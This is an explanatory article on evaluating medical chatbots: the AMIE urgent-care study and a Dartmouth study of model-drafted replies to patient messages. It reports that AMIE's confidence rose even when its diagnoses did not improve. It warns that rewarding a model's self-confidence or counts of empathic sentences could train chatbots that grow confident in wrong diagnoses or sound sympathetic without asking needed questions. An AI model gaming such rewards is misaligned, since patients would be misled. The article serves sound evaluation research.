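A physician watched each chat live through screen sharing and was to stop it if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No physician had to stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate 100 chats would pass without a stop about one time in twenty.

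The chats contained some errors. The preprint describes three occasions when a supervisor spoke up. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, reporting on the *Lancet* version, gives one hallucination and clinical clarifications in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* says the supervisors added missing clinical information in those five. The later count is higher but still small for about 100 chats.

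One doctor also thought that a patient had become more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a cancer, as a possible diagnosis, much as the coarctation patient panicked over a life-expectancy figure. Physicians gave all 98 conversations at least a 3 for empathy, including the one about lymphoma. A possible diagnosis can be medically reasonable and gently worded and still frighten someone for days before the appointment.

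### What a study without a comparison group can show

The study had no comparison group of similar patients who saw the doctor without talking to AMIE first, so it can't show that the chat improved anyone's care. It can show that patients will use such a system, how they rate it and how often a supervisor has to correct it.

Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits and had read AMIE's output before 44 of them. They found it helpful in 33 cases and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. These numbers are encouraging, but the researchers didn't ask whether the changes were for better or worse. They read patients' charts eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis, but did not report whether patients had recovered sooner.

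The patients were also a selected group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, but only patients with a computer and enough English could take part. Triage staff had already ruled out emergencies. Participants knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

The only comparison with doctors covered diagnoses and treatment plans, not conversations. Physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The doctors' plans were more cost-effective and more practical, with top scores for practicality in 91 cases, compared with 73 for AMIE's. The doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record, and they often had AMIE's transcript as well, so AMIE's lower scores may be due more to missing information than to poor judgement. Still, its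 plans were less practical even though it got the top score for empathy in 92 conversations.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. When the first choice proved right, the list was more accurate after the first turn than in the other conversations, and further questions improved it. In the others, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start, but AMIE's stated confidence still rose. This pattern arises partly because the conversations were sorted by how they ended, but it is still a warning for anyone who wants to reward useful questions. Murphy and Saenz could reward a fall in uncertainty because they calculated it from known probabilities. If developers used the chatbot's own confidence instead, they could reward questions that made it more certain of a wrong diagnosis.

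An earlier AMIE study had comparison groups but no real patients. Vedadi and colleagues had actors play 60 scenarios and randomly assigned the consultations to AMIE, to primary-care physicians, or to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All three had to take a history without giving any individual diagnosis or advice. They then wrote a case note and a draft message to the patient, and a more experienced physician either edited the draft, approved it, or asked for a follow-up consultation. AMIE took better histories than either human group, and the decisions after the physician's review were also better.

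Random assignment makes this a fairer test of AMIE against clinicians, but the researchers say the set-up doesn't match existing practice and probably underestimates the clinicians. The patients were also actors following scripts, so the study can't show whether a worried person would tell AMIE more than they would tell a nurse, or whether they would follow the plan.

Oversight also differed. In the simulated study, a physician had to approve each diagnosis before the patient saw it. In the Boston clinic, AMIE presented its list directly to the patient while a physician watched for harm. The approval step would have let a physician remove lymphoma from the list, or explain how unlikely it was, before the patient saw it.

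### Drafting replies to patients' messages

AMIE's prompts told it to ask questions. Researchers at Dartmouth tested what language models do with patients' messages when nobody tells them to.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) draws on about 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their primary-care clinicians from a hospital's messaging system. The researchers used 144,000 of these for training and tested models on 700 messages, of which 100 were partly synthetic so that they could be published. Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, drafted replies to all 700. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS answered only the 100 partly synthetic messages, because the researchers kept real patient data on their own server.

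Seegmiller and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the drafts for empathy. They trained a classifier to label each sentence by its purpose, then counted how many replies contained each kind of sentence. These are the averages for the three small models:

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models without guidance | Models fine-tuned on clinicians' replies | Models trained with TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
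| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| Treatment or test plans | 19% | 82% | 26% | 31% |

Without guidance, the models expressed empathy slightly more often than the clinicians but hardly ever asked about symptoms. They also offered an assessment more than twice as often as the clinicians and a plan more than four times as often. A scorer that counted sympathetic sentences would rate these drafts higher than the clinicians' replies, although the clinicians did far more to find out what was wrong.

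Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes one such case, in which a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft said the medication might require some adjustment to her diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The draft could have opened with sympathy for her nausea, which Dartmouth gives as an example of what AI tends to write. That would have been appropriate, but only the physician's question could have uncovered a pregnancy.

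Some of these gaps may be smaller in everyday practice. The clinicians' column averages three sets of replies, and for two of them the researchers paid clinicians to write good replies using the list of themes as a guide. Busy clinicians probably ask fewer questions. The "empathy" category is also broad, since it includes praise such as "You've been doing a great job with your tapering." Counting assessments doesn't show that they were wrong. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that making so many can lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment, but they didn't check how many of the extra diagnoses and treatments were unnecessary.

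### Why the questions were harder to learn

Fine-tuning on clinicians' replies led the models to diagnose less but not to ask more questions. One possible reason is that the clinicians were short of time and may have asked few questions themselves. Another is that sympathy is appropriate in reply to nearly every message, whereas a model has to work out when to ask a question and which one.

The scoring method can make that difference clear. Seegmiller and colleagues compare each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. Precision $P$ is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, recall $R$ is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers, and the F1 score combines them:

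$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a model puts a sympathetic sentence in every draft, and clinicians include one in 85% of their replies. The model's recall for sympathy is 1 and its precision is 0.85, so its F1 is 0.92. If it also asks about symptoms in every draft, and clinicians do so in 36% of replies, its F1 for those questions is 0.53. A model that doesn't judge what each patient needs can therefore still score high on empathy, but not on symptom questions.

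TADPOLE, the researchers' own training method, did better. It uses AI agents to improve replies one theme at a time, then trains the models on pairs of better and worse replies with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. On the partly synthetic messages, the F1 for asking about symptoms rose from 0.17 to 0.79, and for asking about medication from 0.08 to 0.49. Adding a short description of the eight themes to the prompt, without any training, also raised the share of drafts with symptom questions from 2% to 26%. But assessments and plans remained about as common as before, so the models had mostly added questions to replies that already contained a diagnosis.

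These figures show that a draft included a question about symptoms where the clinician asked one, but not whether it was the right question. In the news report *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*, Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, calls teaching models to ask good follow-up questions "not an easy problem".

Drafts scored low on matching the content of a clinician's actual reply. The best model, Gemini with the theme descriptions, reached 0.26, but when the researchers scored one clinician's reply against another's, the result was only 0.24. Clinicians' replies differ so much that a low score doesn't mean a draft is bad. A developer who used a single clinician's reply as the standard in a reward would penalise many good questions because that clinician hadn't asked them.

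Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the best scores as a 25 to 26% reduction in editing. They calculated this from the text and didn't observe clinicians editing drafts or measure editing time. No patient received the drafts, so the study provides no evidence about whether patients would have understood or acted on them.

A smaller study, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), also found larger differences in empathy than in correctness. Clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. Two systems managed by the hospital scored higher overall than drafts from Epic, a supplier of medical-record software, with the largest differences in completeness and empathy. The clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical recommendations. A hospital that chose between the systems by their empathy scores could easily overestimate how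 much safer the higher-scoring one was.

### Testing whether the score matters

Neither the AMIE study nor the Dartmouth study tested whether patients who received more empathic replies understood more, disclosed more, followed advice more often or became healthier. Jang and colleagues measured comprehension in 13 students playing patients, but did not test whether empathy affected it.

To test whether sympathetic wording or follow-up questions help patients, researchers would have to vary the conversation while keeping the chatbot's medical knowledge the same. They could randomly assign patients to four versions of one chatbot, with or without sympathetic wording and with or without follow-up questions. Comparing patients who use a chatbot with patients who don't wouldn't be enough, because any benefit could come from the medical information. If the questions helped and the wording didn't,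 an empathy reward that combined the two would train chatbots partly for wording that doesn't help patients.

The outcomes would have to be measured independently of the chatbot's scores. To measure disclosure, researchers could list what the doctor later learned and check how much of it the patient had already told the chatbot. To measure comprehension, they could ask patients to explain the advice in their own words a day later. Pharmacy records would show whether patients had collected their tablets.

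Such a trial would need many more patients than the Boston study. If 60% of patients normally follow the advice, detecting a rise to 70% would require about 350 patients with follow-up questions and 350 without. This assumes the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The same 700 patients could also test the sympathetic wording if the two changes work independently. Splitting the 98 Boston patients into two groups would reliably detect only a rise from 60% to about 84%, a larger improvement than sympathetic wording is likely to produce.
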